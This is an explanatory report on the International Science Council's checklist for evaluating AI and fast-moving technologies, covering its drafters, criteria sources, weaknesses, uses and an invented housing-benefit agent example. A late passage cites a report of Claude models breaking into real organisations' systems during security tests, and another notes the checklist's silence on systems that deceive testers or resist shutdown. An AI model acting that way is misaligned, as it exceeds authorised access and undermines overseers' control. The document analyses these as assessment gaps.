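# The International Science Council's framework for evaluating AI and other fast-moving technologies

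## Who wrote the framework and what gap it was meant to fill

The International Science Council (ISC) is a Paris-based non-governmental body whose members are scientific academies, unions and research councils from the natural and social sciences. Its framework for evaluating artificial intelligence (AI) and other fast-moving technologies is a checklist in the form of a long table, with questions about how a technology works and what it may do to individuals, societies, economies and states. The ISC published the first version, *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023), as a discussion paper and invited comment. It then published a revised version, *A guide for policy-makers* (2024). Peter Gluckman, then the ISC's president, and Hema Sridhar, a New Zealand specialist in technology policy, drafted both.

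The ISC released the draft in October 2023, the week before the AI Safety Summit in Britain, according to *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech*, a press release from Koi Tū, the New Zealand think tank where both drafters worked. The ISC released the guide in April 2024 and used *Unlocking the Future* (2024) to promote it to the ministers about to meet in Paris at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

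### The council and the two drafters

The ISC was formed in 2018, when the International Council for Science, which represented the natural sciences, merged with the International Social Science Council (InterAcademy Partnership, 2021). By 2024 it had more than 240 member organisations. In *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*, Gluckman described its job as linking working scientists with the multilateral system, meaning the United Nations (UN) and other bodies in which states act together. The ISC based its case for entering the AI debate on its membership. The drafters wrote that most contributors to the debate came from industry or the major technological powers, and that a body with members across the world and across the disciplines could offer advice from outside those groups.

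Gluckman was the first Chief Science Advisor to New Zealand's prime minister, from 2009 to 2018, and became president of the ISC in October 2021 (International Science Council, 2021). He was president during both releases of the framework. Robbert Dijkgraaf, a Dutch physicist and former education minister, succeeded him in October 2026 at a congress in Beijing (Linthorst, 2026, *Robbert Dijkgraaf is het nieuwe gezicht van de internationale wetenschap*). Gluckman still directs Koi Tū: The Centre for Informed Futures, and Koi Tū's *Our people* now also lists him as managing trustee.

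He and his team from the prime minister's science advisory office set up Koi Tū in 2019. The think tank spent its first years inside the University of Auckland and became fully independent in 2025, according to Koi Tū's *About* page. Philanthropy pays for most of its work. It also takes contracts from government and industry, as long as they don't compromise its independence.

At the launch, Gluckman credited Sridhar with leading the writing team. She came to Koi Tū from government, where she had spent nearly twenty years, mostly in defence and national security, according to the Institute of Directors' *Hema Sridhar*. Her roles there included Chief Science Advisor for Defence. She was Koi Tū's strategic adviser for technological futures in 2023 and 2024 and is now its deputy director.

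Neither ISC paper mentions Koi Tū. Both list Gluckman as ISC president and Sridhar as a senior research fellow at the University of Auckland, which was accurate enough while the university still housed the think tank. But readers of the papers alone would not learn that one of the two drafters ran the centre where the other worked. Koi Tū described that connection in the October 2023 press release and again in *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework*, where it presented the pair as lead authors. The papers record wide consultation but no vote by the ISC's members, so the framework is best read as the work of a small team, advised by many people and published under the ISC's name.

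### From assessor to checklist

Before it wrote the checklist, the ISC considered becoming an independent assessor of fast-moving AI technologies. Gluckman told the launch audience that leading scientists had asked him about eighteen months earlier, as the argument over AI was heating up, whether the ISC would take on this role. He found the idea "superficially appealing", but after discussions in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels, he and his colleagues decided it was impractical.

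He gave no reasons in the speech. The two papers contain a partial explanation, though the drafters did not offer it as one. They observed that digital technologies go from development to release very quickly, and that some of their properties become apparent only afterwards. An assessor would have had to examine systems as quickly as companies released them, then re-examine those it had already judged. This work would have been unfamiliar and expensive for a council of academies and scientific unions.

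The International Science Council (ISC) chose to supply the questions and leave the assessing to governments, regulators, companies and civil society groups. It said in 2023 that the framework "would not act as an assessment body". The framework was meant to be a basis for whatever assessments or regulatory processes other people built.

It is unclear who first suggested a checklist, because the accounts differ. According to the speech, the scientists asked for an assessor and the ISC offered something else. According to the 2023 draft, "a number of academics and policy experts" had proposed the checklist itself and wanted the ISC to produce and maintain it. The accounts could both be true if the request changed during the months of discussion. The draft says the ISC had considered "a non-governmental assessment process" before settling on a framework, and its acknowledgements say the people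 consulted generally endorsed the checklist approach.

Some of the ISC's advisers had already publicly called for a new international body. In *G20 must set up an international panel on technological change*, published in the Hindustan Times in March 2023, Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan (2023) urged India to use its year as host of the G20, the forum of large economies, to start an international study of rapid technological change and its effects. Martin Rees is a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy; Shivaji Sondhi is a physicist at Oxford; and K VijayRaghavan was principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. In the Hindustan Times' *Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech* (2026), they wrote that the panel "would have been" there to help humanity through a turbulent period as advances in AI and biology left the laboratory, which implies that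 the G20 never created it. They argued, as reproduced in Telecom Live's *Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech*, that the major powers needed a shared understanding of what was happening before they could act effectively.

These three may be the scientists who approached Gluckman, but the evidence does not establish it. Both ISC papers thank all three. The 2024 guide cites the article in its first footnote, but only to support the remark that AI provokes fears ranging from the individual to the geostrategic level, and the 2023 draft does not cite it at all. Gluckman named nobody, and his eighteen months, counted back from April 2024, lead to the autumn of 2022, roughly five months before the article appeared, though he may have been counting loosely.

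Many others wanted new institutions in 2023. The German Marshall Fund's *The G20 Summit* describes how, by the time the G20 leaders met that September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had called for an expert body like the UN's climate panel, and others had suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The ISC offered something more modest, a checklist that a ministry could use without waiting for a treaty or a secretariat.

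The UN has since created a panel whose role is closer to the one the ISC turned down. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the confirmation of 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. The panel's task is to provide evidence-based analysis for policy-making worldwide, which falls well short of judging individual products.

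### The gap between principles and rules

Gluckman and Sridhar justified the checklist by pointing to a gap between broad statements of principle and the first attempts at regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act. They called it an "ontological gap" between high-level principles and their use in regulation, policy and governance. The statements of principle had come from the OECD, the UN's educational and scientific agency UNESCO, the European Commission and, by 2024, the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit.

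In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, but in information science an ontology is an ordered inventory of the kinds of things in a field. The second sense of "ontological" fits better here, because the drafters next ask in the 2023 draft what "taxonomy of considerations" a regulator might need. They thought regulators had values to aim at and were starting to acquire legal powers, but had no agreed list of what to look at.

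The framework describes the aim of ethical principles for AI as "lawful, ethical, robust and responsible use", but a word like "robust" is hard for a regulator to apply. Suppose a health regulator must decide whether hospitals may use an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. "Robust" means that the system should not fail easily, but it doesn't specify whether to inspect the training data, the system's behaviour after installation or the hospital's plans for a breakdown. The framework's checklist has a question on each of these: whether the dataset is representative and complete enough, whether the model changes as it meets new data in the field, and whether a disruption would affect essential services. A regulator can put these questions to a developer or a hospital and expect an answer. The regulator must still decide how noisy the data may be and how much change is tolerable,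 so the checklist is more specific than a principle but less specific than an enforceable rule.

Gluckman argued at the launch that high-level principles are relatively easy to write and have little practical effect. He asked "What would you regulate and why?" and said that jumping from principles to generic regulation is "almost meaningless" for a technology that moves so fast.

That is somewhat overstated. The AI Act is a general law covering many uses of AI, and in the 2024 guide he and Sridhar count it as part of a shift towards more enforceable, if "somewhat narrow", regulation. There was also earlier work between principles and rules. The drafters took much of their material from an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and a 2018 report on digital wellbeing that Gluckman had co-written, though they considered both too restricted in purpose. It would be more accurate to say that lists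 existed, but none covered the range from a user's mental health to the balance of power between states.

### The premises behind the questions

In drawing up the list, the drafters assumed that enough credible experts had voiced concern about AI "to encourage a relatively precautionary approach" and that some of the possible harms "could be existential in magnitude". They did not explain what "relatively" meant. Strict precaution would require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, while a looser version would only ask officials to examine a technology early and broadly. The framework fits the looser version because it sets no condition under which a technology must be refused.

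Gluckman has made similar points in public, though not uniformly. In Koi Tū's first press release he said that throughout history "all technologies get used", for good purposes and bad, which makes steering a technology the realistic aim. By April 2024 he was also telling Koi Tū that people need to consider whether to permit a specific technology or use at all. The second position is more demanding for a government, because someone must be willing to refuse permission.

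The drafters also insisted that evaluators consider the whole context of use. They reasoned that AI is a class of technologies with many applications and types of user, so judging the software alone would miss most of what matters. The same language model raises different issues in a classroom and in a defence ministry. They asked evaluators to consider effects on individuals, on social and civic life and on relations between states, and to distinguish a platform's general problems from those that arise in one application of it. This approach reflects a broad idea of harm. Gluckman said that "negative" used to mean a bomb or some other weapon, but now covers what a technology does to society, mental health and democracy. The resulting list of questions is long, and the drafters gave none of them priority, so evaluators have no guidance on where to start.

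The remaining premise is that any framework should ideally come from someone other than governments and companies, because both have "understandable interests" in how people see AI, as the drafters wrote in 2023. In the 2024 guide, they stated that their own framework had met this condition.

In the acknowledgements of both papers, the ISC thanks, among others, Rees, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's executive director; Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal who now sits on the new UN panel; and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology. In the guide, it also thanks David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge specialist in the public understanding of risk. None of the people named is listed with a technology company, which supports the claim of distance from industry.

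The framework's distance from government is less clear. Gill was a serving UN official, and another adviser, Chor Pharn Lee, worked in the Singapore prime minister's office. Both drafters had been government science advisers. New Zealand's ambassador to France hosted the launch of the guide, with the country's science and technology minister as special guest. None of this shows that any state influenced the questions, and a tool for policy-makers would probably be worse if no policy-maker had seen it in draft. But the framework has the independence of experienced government advisers working outside government, which is weaker than having no connection to government.

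## What the checklist asks and where its questions come from

The table in the 2024 guide lists criteria, each made up of a short label, such as "Privacy", and one or more questions to ask about a technology. The criteria are grouped into nine dimensions, which belong to five broader categories. The wellbeing category covers the individual, society and civic life. The technology category covers data, model, and task and output. The other three categories, trade, the environment and geopolitics, have one dimension each.

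In the web version, the International Science Council (ISC) put a coloured dot beside each criterion to show its source. Yellow marks criteria from the OECD's (2022) *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*. Red marks criteria derived from Gluckman and Allen's (2018) *Understanding wellbeing in the context of rapid digital and associated transformations*, a report for the International Network for Government Science Advice (INGSA), which Gluckman chaired at the time. Green marks new criteria drawn from consultation, feedback and a literature review. The ISC gave no totals, so the figures below are this report's own count from the web version.

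| Dimension | Criteria (own count) | From the OECD | From the INGSA report | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual / self | 16 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Society / social life | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Economic context (trade) | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Civic life | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Geostrategic / geopolitical | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Environmental | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Data and input | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Model | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
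| Task and output | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 38 | 17 | 19 |

Just over half of the criteria come from the OECD. They make up nearly all of the technical part of the table, where only one line in 27 is new.

### Technical and economic questions

The OECD wrote its framework for officials who need to describe an AI system used in a particular setting. A self-driving car and an algorithm that recommends videos to children raise different problems, so a policy-maker has to know what kind of system is involved before choosing rules for it. The OECD grouped its criteria under People & Planet, Economic Context, Data & Input, AI Model, and Task & Output, and linked most of them to the AI principles it had adopted in 2019. The ISC kept the last four groups as dimensions in its own framework and moved the People & Planet criteria to the individual dimension.

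Under data and input, "Provenance of the data" concerns whether the data came from experts, people who supplied them, observation or a computer. The source matters for consent because someone who applies for a licence knows that an agency is collecting data, but someone looking at a picture online may not know that the website is timing how long they look. "Identifiability" concerns whether the holder has anonymised personal data or only replaced names with aliases, which whoever assigned them may be able to reverse.

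Some of the model criteria help to settle who is responsible for a failure. Under "Type of AI model", evaluators ask whether a system relies on rules that people wrote, patterns in data, or both. Errors in written rules are comparatively easy to find, while the mathematics inside a neural network can be impossible for people to follow. Under "Development/maintenance", they ask whether every customer uses the same model or someone has adapted it. The OECD's experts reasoned that an organisation that retrains a model takes on much of the responsibility for managing its risks.

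Under task and output, "System's level of autonomy" concerns how far a system acts by itself. The OECD distinguished four levels:

- The system only advises.
- It acts if a person agrees.
- It acts unless a person vetoes the action.
- It acts with no human involvement.

"Evaluation" concerns whether standards or methods exist for judging the system's output. Without them, an operator may not notice that it is malfunctioning.

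In the economic dimension, "Impacts on critical activities" covers whether a breakdown would affect essential services or infrastructure. A system used in a critical sector may not itself be critical. The OECD's example is a hospital's system for recording working time. "Breadth of deployment" matters because a fault in a system used across several countries reaches more people than the same fault in a pilot project. The ISC added "Technological sovereignty", which covers whether a wish to control the whole AI supply chain is driving behaviour.

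The ISC took over most of the OECD's questions almost word for word but left out the answers, including the four levels of autonomy and the nine-step scale for technical maturity. It also dropped most of the OECD's explanations, which appear in notes headed "Why does this matter?", and the marks on 13 criteria for which the OECD thought objective and consistent information might be hard to find. A busy official may prefer the much shorter document that resulted. But two ministries that assess the same product with the ISC table alone could describe its autonomy in terms that nobody can compare, and a reader without technical training won't learn from the table why it matters whether a model is "generative or discriminative". An evaluator would do well to consult the OECD document alongside the ISC's for the technical dimensions.

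The colour marks are also not entirely reliable. A two-page summary by the OECD (2022) lists 37 criteria. The ISC merged two of them, on business function and business model, and added "Degree of human involvement", which appears in the OECD's survey of users but not in the summary. It also gave a yellow dot to "Potential for identity, values or knowledge manipulation", which is in neither the summary nor the survey. The closest match in the OECD report is a remark that personalised content can conflict with people's right to self-determination and contribute to disinformation. If that criterion is the ISC's own, the count becomes 37 from the OECD and 20 new.

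### Questions about wellbeing

The individual dimension is the longest because it draws heavily on both older sources. The criteria it takes from the OECD are used to identify whom a system affects. In the OECD's credit-scoring example, the user is a bank employee with no special training, while the people affected include loan applicants, who cannot opt out. An evaluator who considered only the user would miss the applicants, so it makes sense that the checklist has separate lines for "Users' AI competency", "Impacted stakeholder" and "Optionality".

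Most of the other wellbeing criteria come from the 2018 report, which Gluckman and Allen wrote at the OECD's request. They argued that existing wellbeing statistics, which emphasized material conditions such as housing and employment, would miss much of what digital technology was changing. They therefore started with long-established human institutions before turning to the technology. Following the political economist Elinor Ostrom, they used "institution" broadly, to include informal norms as well as laws and governments.

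Their instrument consists of three tables, for the institutions of self, of social life and of civic life. For each institution, they described how it used to work, what it was becoming, and the opportunities and possible unintended consequences of the change. Users were to consider each institution in light of four kinds of technology: monitoring and information, automation, AI, and communication. Researchers and officials tried this at a workshop in London in April 2018. The ISC dropped the four categories, presumably because its users would assess one technology at a time.

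The ISC's "Human development" criterion, for example, comes from a line in the old table. Gluckman and Allen described a shift from learning by imitating family and caregivers towards learning from devices. They thought this could give isolated or disadvantaged communities better education, but might also weaken children's attention and social skills. The criterion keeps the concern about skills, attention and personality. It matters most for products aimed at small children, since the 2018 report identifies the years up to age five as the core period for developing empathy and self-control.

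In the society dimension, "Public education" covers teachers' roles and whether a system widens or narrows the digital divide between students. For example, a school that relies on pupils bringing their own devices can make inequality among them more obvious. "Distorted realities", a new checklist item, covers whether people's methods for telling what is true still work. Courts and newsrooms depend on these methods, so a failure would affect many more people than the users of any one product.

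The civic criterion "Rule of law" concerns whether anyone remains accountable when an algorithm causes harm, such as whether a person wrongly refused a benefit has someone to appeal to. Two of the new civic criteria are "Scientific system", which covers research integrity and public trust in science, and "Indigenous knowledge", which covers the risk that a system will corrupt or misappropriate what a community knows.

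The ISC kept 16 of the 20 institutions in the 2018 tables and added mental health, which the same report had treated as a priority area. It left out self-sufficiency, friendship, romantic partnership and family. The last three are odd omissions from a checklist about AI, because Gluckman and Allen had already raised friendship with robots and emotional relationships between people and machines. The ISC's "Social interactions" criterion includes a question about "meaningful human contact, including emotional relationships", but a reader could easily take that to mean relationships between people.

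For some criteria, the ISC took its questions only from the 2018 table's column of unintended consequences and left out the column of benefits. Its questions under "Opportunities for self-expression and self-actualization" are about artifice, self-doubt and false claims of expertise. In the 2018 table, that label was the name of an institution, and the benefits listed for it included greater freedom of expression and easier entry into a chosen field. The ISC also left out the benefits for "Autonomy" and "Measures of self-worth". Other criteria do cover benefits. Evaluators ask whether a system could "advance or undermine" public health goals and whether it could ease mental health problems as well as cause them. Gluckman told the launch audience that the checklist covered both positive and negative dimensions, but an official who answered only the printed questions would collect more harms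 than benefits.

### What the ISC added

The geostrategic dimension is the ISC's largest addition. The OECD had excluded military uses of AI from its framework, and Gluckman and Allen had discussed state power mainly where platform companies were weakening national regulation. The ISC's seven new criteria cover ways a technology can alter relations between states. "Dual-use applications" concerns whether a civilian system also has military uses, in which case a trade or science ministry cannot sensibly assess it alone. "Precision surveillance" concerns systems trained on people's behavioural and biological data, which somebody could use to exploit them. Under "Fragmentation of global order", evaluators ask whether countries could form separate regulatory blocs that hinder cooperation and create room for conflict.

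Some of the wording resembles earlier work that the ISC did not credit. The World Economic Forum's *The new geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (2018) warns of "cyber-colonization", in which powerful states use AI and biotechnology to understand and perhaps control other countries' populations and ecosystems. One of the ISC's questions describes the same danger in nearly the same words. The ISC labelled it "Digital colonization" in the PDF of the guide, but the web version uses the milder "Digital competition".

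The questions under "Shift in global powers" closely follow *The AI Power Paradox*, including the term "technopolar" for an order in which technology companies hold powers that once belonged to states. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) credits that claim to a 2023 publication by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

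The ISC said it had reviewed the literature, and there is nothing wrong with borrowing a good question. But claims about the world order are hard to turn into questions about a product. An official can find out whether a navigation system for drones has military uses, but studying that system won't show whether technology companies have become sovereign actors. Such criteria are more useful to a foreign ministry thinking about AI in general than to a regulator deciding on an application.

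The environmental dimension is also new, though the OECD had mentioned the environment within a broader criterion on wellbeing. It has only two lines. The first covers whether a system uses more energy and other resources than it saves. For route-planning software for lorries, an evaluator would compare the electricity used for computing with the fuel saved on the road. The second covers where the energy comes from, because the same consumption causes far more emissions on a coal-fired grid than on a renewable one. Water, minerals and discarded hardware have no separate lines.

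### A checklist without weights

The framework states that "No single consideration included here should be treated as a priority" and that evaluators should therefore examine them all. It gives the criteria no weights, scores or thresholds, so the format of a dataset formally has the same standing as the effect on human rights.

There are good reasons to avoid fixed weights in a document for worldwide use. The drafters noted that values differ between regions and cultures and affect how people see a technology. A total score would also let many small benefits cancel one grave harm. The OECD, by contrast, had intended its own criteria as a basis for a weighted risk-assessment tool and planned further work on how to combine criteria that depend on one another.

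Although the table assigns no weights, it isn't neutral. Twelve lines concern the model and two the environment, so an agency that simply counted its concerns could record six times as many about the model. Many questions begin with "could" or "is there a potential", and for a general-purpose language model the answer to most of these is yes. A few refer to what is likely, but none calls for an estimate of how probable or how severe a harm would be. The OECD lists both probability and severity among the typical grounds for deciding how risky an AI application is. An evaluator who completes the table will have a long list of possible effects and will need another method to rank them.

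Gluckman defended requiring users to consider every item by comparing the framework to a pilot's checklist. A pilot has to go through the whole list, even when she expects to find nothing wrong. The comparison supports the case against skipping items. For example, an official assessing software that ranks emergency patients might never think of Indigenous knowledge, but having to consider it could reveal that the training data underrepresent an Indigenous population. If the item turns out to be irrelevant, the official loses only a minute.

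The comparison fails in other respects. Each item on a pilot's list has a known correct state, such as a flap set to a certain angle, and the aircraft does not leave until the item is right. The ISC's questions are open, experts may disagree about the answers, and a bad answer has no automatic consequence. The checklist can make sure that a subject comes up, but people may still leave it unresolved. A pilot's list is also written for one type of aircraft, whereas the ISC expected users to expand its questions to fit their own context. Gluckman called the checklist provisional.

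The checklist covers several subjects more than once. Disinformation appears in the individual dimension under manipulation and again under self-worth, where the concern is damage to personal reputation. It is also listed separately in the geostrategic dimension, and "News media" and "Distorted realities" cover related subjects. Loss of skills is spread across "Autonomy", "Human development" and "Human-machine interaction". The ISC acknowledged after consultation that some implications extend across categories. The repetition is tedious but useful, since a health ministry and a foreign ministry will look for disinformation in different places. It would be a bigger problem if the checklist used scores, because evaluators would then count the same harm several times.

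The ISC also described the framework as "immediately transferable" to quantum technology and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Gluckman said in his speech that it would need only "minor amendments". But according to a footnote in the guide, the technological criteria are specific to AI and will need revision for other technologies. Those criteria make up 27 of the 74. To assess an engineered microbe, a regulator would have to replace questions about training data and model type with questions about, say, whether the organism can spread or exchange genes with others. Most of the remaining criteria, which cover social and political questions, would carry over, since an engineered microbe can affect public health, trade or military balance as software can.

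### Coverage of severe risks

The drafters accepted that some harms from AI could be existential, but the table has no heading for catastrophe, and the relevant criteria are scattered across it. "System's level of autonomy" and "Degree of human involvement" bear on whether people could step in before a system did serious damage. "Impacts on critical activities" bears on how far a failure would spread, and "Model evolution" on whether a system that passed its tests might behave differently later. "Dual-use applications" relates to weapons.

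The model dimension has one new criterion, "Computational limitation", under which evaluators ask whether it is possible to predict "capability jumps or scaling laws". A capability jump is a sudden gain in what a model can do, and scaling laws are regularities in how models improve as developers use more data and computing power. The answer matters because a regulator who approves one version of a model needs some idea of what the next will be able to do. The table doesn't explain how to find out, and a non-specialist would not expect the label to cover dangerous abilities. Under another criterion, "Human evolution", evaluators ask whether language models or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could change the course of human evolution. An official could hardly answer that for a particular product.

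No criterion covers systems that act against their operators' intentions. In a note on systems that pursue a goal by trial and error, the OECD had warned that they may drift from intended behaviour when people specify the goal imperfectly, and that their power may need limits. The ISC adopted the OECD's question about tasks but left out this warning. It also included nothing on whether a system might deceive its testers or resist being switched off. Someone who already worries about such behaviour could raise it under autonomy or evaluation, but a checklist is supposed to help people who would not have thought of it.

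The table only partly covers deliberate misuse. It includes disinformation, surveillance and military use, but not whether a criminal could use a system to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. It also has no question about how well the developer has protected the system against attack. The OECD had suggested asking, in a discussion of robustness, whether the organisation deploying a system had tested it by playing a "bad actor" and trying to break it.

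## How the checklist is meant to be used and how well that can work

In the 2024 guide, the International Science Council proposed seven uses for its table, which it also offers as an editable spreadsheet. It described each use in a few sentences but gave no instructions, so readers have to work out who would fill in the table and what would happen next.

### The seven uses

The table is most helpful to people who need a list of subjects to consider. The ISC's main example is a government writing a national AI strategy, which would use the table to link broad principles to assessment. Officials could send it to ministries, companies, unions and civil society groups and ask each to mark the lines where it expects harm or benefit. They would all be responding to the same list, though the government would still have to choose which concerns deserve money or legislation. The ISC said the framework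 could establish a "validated common taxonomy" for this purpose. "Validated" is too strong, because the ISC reported consultation and favourable feedback but no test of whether different people understand the categories the same way.

A legal team could use the table to review existing laws, standards and policies by writing each one beside the criteria it covers and looking for empty rows. Under "Mental health", it might find rules on medical devices but nothing on chatbots that people use for companionship. The team would have to use its own legal judgement to decide whether an empty row calls for a new law, and whether the laws in a filled row offer any protection, since they may not be enforced.

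People who write ethical codes could make a similar comparison by asking which of their principles applies to each criterion. A code based on fairness, privacy and transparency would not cover staff losing their skills or the source of a system's electricity. The writers would still have to decide whether those omissions matter and how to settle conflicts between principles, such as when an agency can check a system for ethnic bias only by collecting data on ethnicity.

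For public discussion, an agency could publish its completed table before introducing a system and invite people to dispute the answers. The ISC hopes this would help establish a social licence, meaning informal public acceptance. Sridhar told Koi Tū that companies should also be thinking about how to get one. For the table to be much more than publicity, the agency would have to write its answers in plain language, reach people who never read consultation papers and be willing to change its plans.

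The table is less helpful for horizon scanning, the search for early signs of future risks. A foresight team could write a scenario for each criterion, and the ISC noted that its categories broadly match those in a 2023 report by the UN's AI advisory body. The ISC also suggested that users could "test the severity of emerging risks", but the table has no severity scale, so the team would have to supply its own, along with estimates of probability and timing.

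The same difficulty arises when a government plans its own use of AI. The ISC wrote that agencies could use the framework to "define appropriate risk thresholds" and to identify stakeholders and responsibilities. The table helps with stakeholders, but it contains no method for setting a threshold. A threshold needs a condition and a consequence, such as a rule that no system may stop a payment until a person has read the file. Canada's government has a questionnaire that calculates an impact level for an automated decision system and gives guidance for that level, as Aiken noted in *Classifying AI Systems* (2021). An agency using the ISC table would have to devise its own calculation and guidance.

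### Impact assessments and the EU AI Act

The checklist's remaining use is as a foundation for impact assessments, which are structured studies of how a system may affect people and society. The ISC described the EU AI Act's requirement much too broadly when it wrote that organisations that provide AI tools or adopt AI in their processes must carry out such an assessment.

The relevant rule is Article 27 of the AI Act, whose amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It requires some deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. These deployers are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They need an assessment only for systems that the Act classes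 as high-risk, and systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The requirement does not apply to a shop that installs a customer-service chatbot, or to providers, the companies that develop and sell AI systems. Providers have separate duties to document high-risk products and show that these meet the Act's requirements. The drafters may have confused these duties with the deployers' duty to carry out an assessment.

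The duty also starts later than the guide's present tense implied. The Act came into force in August 2024, four months after the guide appeared, and most high-risk rules were due to apply two years later. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, will now take effect on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made these changes, legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

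The ISC table would cover only part of an Article 27 assessment. It would help a deployer identify the people affected and the harms they might suffer. The deployer would have to use its own knowledge to describe how the system fits into its procedures, how long and how often it will run, who will oversee it, and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The EU's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire template for these assessments, which deployers will have to complete and submit to the authorities whatever other checklist they use.

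The table's breadth could still be useful. Deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, warns that this could narrow the new assessments to data protection risks. An official who had worked through the ISC's lines on accountability, discrimination and access to services would have issues other than privacy to include.

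### An invented example: an agent for housing benefit

In this invented case, a welfare ministry in an EU country is considering an AI agent, a language model that can operate software and carry out a series of steps by itself. The agent would answer questions about housing benefit, ask claimants for missing documents and draft decisions for caseworkers to sign. In a trial, it cut the average wait for a decision from five weeks to six days. The project team had planned to check only privacy and accuracy, but the ministry asks it to go through the ISC table. Eight of the team's answers are below.

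| Criterion | Dimension | The team's answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Optionality | Individual | Claimants can ask to speak to a person but cannot refuse an AI-drafted decision. An appeal takes four months. |
| Human-machine interaction | Individual | Each caseworker would sign about 60 drafts a day. New staff would never learn to calculate an award themselves. |
| Digital divide | Economic context | One claimant in eight applies on paper. The budget assumes that the ministry will close a third of its local offices. |
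| Rule of law | Civic life | The caseworker who signs a decision answers for it. Nobody answers for wrong advice in the chat. |
| Digital competition | Geostrategic | A foreign company would process the records of 300,000 households on servers abroad. |
| Appropriateness and quality of the data | Data and input | Most files in the trial came from people with steady jobs. Few came from people with irregular earnings. |
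| System's level of autonomy | Task and output | The agent cannot issue decisions. It can request documents, and it closes a claim if none arrive within 14 days. |
| Evaluation | Task and output | Drafts matched experienced caseworkers' decisions in 94% of trial files. Nobody tested long conversations or forged documents. |

The team makes its most serious discovery while working through the autonomy line. The project papers describe an agent that only drafts decisions, which is true of awards and refusals. But the agent also closes claims without a caseworker seeing it, and this ends a household's application just as a refusal does. The team notices this only because the question makes it list everything the agent does. The digital divide line leads the team to the plan to close offices, which a technical review would have missed because the plan is in the budget and has nothing to do with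 the software.

Some answers lead to an obvious next step. The ministry can require a caseworker to approve every closure, name someone responsible for the chat, and repeat the trial with claimants who have irregular earnings. Repeating the trial is important because, as the European Union's legislators noted, biased eligibility tools can shut groups of people out of public services.

Other answers leave the decision open. Whether 94% is good enough depends on how often two caseworkers agree with each other, and on whether the other 6% are mostly small overpayments or wrongful refusals to people about to lose their homes. The ministry must also weigh those errors against the benefit of everyone else waiting a month less, and the table has no weights for making that comparison. Similarly, the table alerts the team to the risk of using foreign servers, but somebody must still decide how much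 to pay for a domestic supplier.

The example also shows how a voluntary checklist could matter legally. If the ministry introduced the agent in mid-2027, it might have until August 2030 to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules. The supplier might also argue that those rules don't apply. Annex III covers access to essential services, but FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* notes exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and some activities that a person reviews. The team's answer on autonomy would weaken that argument, because nobody reviews the closures.

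### Questions that no longer separate one system from another

Suppose the ministry then compares this agent with a rival product. Under "Type of AI model", both are statistical because they learned from data, perhaps with some ordinary software rules around them. Under "Generative or discriminative", both are generative because they produce new material rather than only sorting or scoring what they receive. These answers are correct, but since they are the same for both products, they tell the team almost nothing about which one to buy.

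These questions were more useful when the OECD wrote them, because it wanted to classify systems as different as a credit-scoring tool and a program that plays the board game Go. The OECD also classified GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as used for creative writing. It recorded the model as statistical, generative and proprietary, which would also fit many of the agents on sale in 2026. It rated GPT-3's autonomy as low because, as the OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022) explained, a person had to act before the model's text had any effect. That answer has changed, since the ministry's agent sends requests and closes claims itself. The OECD's entry for GPT-3's evaluation methods was "TBD", to be determined.

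Autonomy and evaluation therefore deserve most of an assessor's time. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. So an assessor should find out what an agent can technically reach as well as what its instructions allow, and should test how it behaves when something in its surroundings is wrong. The ISC's single question on autonomy allows for these checks but doesn't prompt them.

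A few of the model questions are still worth answering. Answering "Model evolution" would show whether the agent might change after the ministry has tested it. Answering "Rights associated with model" would help establish whether the ministry could keep using a version the supplier wanted to withdraw.

### Evidence on whether people give the same answers

The ISC reported no trial of its table. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which tested in September and December 2020 whether ordinary people could classify AI systems with a written framework. Aiken, CSET's director of data science and research, recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read short descriptions of three to five systems, such as a missile defence system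 or a tool for spotting icebergs, and classified them with one of four frameworks. Together they made 1,831 classifications.

Three of the frameworks covered only a system's autonomy and impact, each in different wording. The fourth, an early version of the OECD's, covered nine characteristics. Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of participants chose the same label for a characteristic of a system, and accurate if at least 65% chose the experts' label. With the early OECD framework, 51% of the classifications were consistent and 48% were accurate. The best of the shorter frameworks reached 44% on both measures.

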